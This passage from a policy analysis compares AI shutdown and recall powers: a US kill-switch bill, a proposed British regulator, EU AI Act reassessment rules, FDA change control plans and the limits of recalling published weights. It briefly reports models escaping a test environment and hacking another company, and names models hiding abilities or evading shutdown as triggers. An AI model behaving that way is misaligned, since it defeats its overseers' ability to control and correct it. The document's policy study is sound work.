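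### A kill switch in American law

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, announced in July 2026. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow down or shut down a dangerous model, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. Developers would have to report incidents and build the technical means to suspend their models. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day.

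The events that could justify an order include a loss of control, attempts by a model to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Lieu and Moran announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The list fits that incident well but fits Fable 5 poorly, since nobody had died and the model had not hidden anything or escaped. If the list is exhaustive, officials who feared misuse by hackers would have had to wait for serious damage or go back to export controls.

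A shutdown also harms people who did nothing wrong. Ofonagoro warns in *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* that a company whose AI system suddenly goes offline may be unable to operate unless it can switch to another model at once. Hospitals and power companies may one day be in that position, and a regulator that knows this might hesitate to order a shutdown at all. The bill's option of slowing a model down would help, as would requiring critical users to keep a substitute ready.

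### The British proposal for a power to stop

Britain has no equivalent power over frontier models. In November 2026 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a deployment (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). AISI tests models for the government but is not a regulator. It depends on developers' cooperation and cannot make a company act when their safety assessments differ.

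Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's proposal for a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This division would address Liu's complaint about the NSA, whose director both sets and applies the American standard.

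The regulator could use its powers at any point from training to general use, so it could still act on a problem it missed at an early stage. But most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee acknowledges that they are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. The regulator could keep a model from British customers, but it would need help from other governments to halt training in California.

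### When a change creates a new gate

If a product changes enough to need a new decision, an authority does not have to reopen the old one. Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the purpose for which the provider had assessed the system. The provider must then carry out a new assessment, even if only existing customers will use the new version. If another company makes the modification, that company takes over the provider's duties.

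The same idea governs high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, which for the sensitive uses will be in December 2027. The rules will cover an older system only if its design changes significantly after that date. Software for choosing job applicants that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without the required assessment, as long as its maker doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

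This spares companies from reassessing every old product at once, but it also gives them a reason not to improve those products. For example, if a provider redesigns an old system to make it less biased, the change could bring the whole system under the Act, while leaving the bias in place would not. The Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models by requiring developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 to comply by August 2027, whether or not they change anything.

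American medical device law lets a company get some changes approved in advance. A company normally needs the FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is impractical for software that its maker retrains every few months. Since December 2022 the FDA has had explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without applying again.

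For example, the plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans might let the company retrain it on images from new scanners and release any version that still finds at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours as well, it would need a new application, because the plan covers only strokes.

Such a plan works if the company can predict what a change will do and a test can confirm it. Neither is certain for a frontier model, since further training can produce abilities that nobody thought to test for. Such plans would suit changes to safeguards better. A regulator could let a developer tighten its filters at any time, as Anthropic did in June, but require a new assessment before the developer loosened them.

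The British committee would go further and require reassessment after a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use. Use matters because a model can become more dangerous when someone connects it to a power grid, even if its weights stay the same. But a rule triggered only by such changes would not have required a reassessment of Fable 5, because only people's knowledge of the model changed between 9 and 12 June. An authority therefore also needs the power to act on new information.

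### Why nobody can recall published weights

These powers work only if someone can still switch the model off or alter it. Anthropic could do both because Fable 5 runs on computers it controls. Every request passes through the company's filters, so a new filter protects everyone at once.

Some developers publish a model's weights as a file that anyone can download. A person with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's knowledge, leave out the developer's filters, and train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. If the developer later discovers a serious flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but people who want the flaw will keep the old one. A recall order could make websites remove the file and stop law-abiding companies from using it, but it would be least effective against the authority's main concern, people who intend to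 misuse the model.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause $100 million of harm in each month of use, and that users would discover the flaw after three months. If the developer can then switch the model off, the expected harm is 0.02 × 3 × $100 million, or $6 million. If the developer has published the weights and people keep using them for three years, the expected harm is 0.02 × 36 × $100 million, or $72 million. A $20 million test that was certain to find the flaw would be worth its price only in the second case. At the last gate, a regulator can therefore sensibly accept an incomplete assessment for a model on the developer's servers and reject the same assessment for published weights.

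The British committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap that needs stronger safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) objects that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has shown how to achieve it safely. It proposes a tiered approach, in which developers may release a model more openly as they demonstrate more safety. For instance, a developer could first offer the model through its own servers, then give selected researchers the weights, and publish them only if months of use reveal nothing serious. Publication, which is irreversible, would then come last, when the evidence about the model's safety is best.

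There are good arguments against making this gate too strict. Published weights let independent researchers study a model closely, and they free users from depending on one company or government. Businesses running their own copy of an open model in June 2026 had no reason to fear an order like the one that shut down Fable 5. Developers in other countries may also publish similar models. The British committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, and Nextgov reports that these are beginning to show cyber abilities similar to those of major American models. Once one such model is public, blocking an equally capable one prevents little harm. This argument is much weaker for a model that is clearly ahead of everything already published.

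If the developer in the invented case wanted to publish the weights at the third gate, the condition drafted for its training authorisation would need two changes. Users could remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy, so the evaluators would have to repeat the loss-of-control tests without safeguards, and again after trying to retrain the model for harmful purposes.

The regulator's right to add tests also ends once it confirms that the developer has passed. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the regulator could extend that right past general release and add a power to suspend access. The extension would achieve very little once the weights are published. The regulator should therefore approve general release only through the developer's servers, and make publication of the weights a fourth gate with its own application. The biological tests would have to be complete by that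 gate, because the regulator could not remove a danger discovered after publication.
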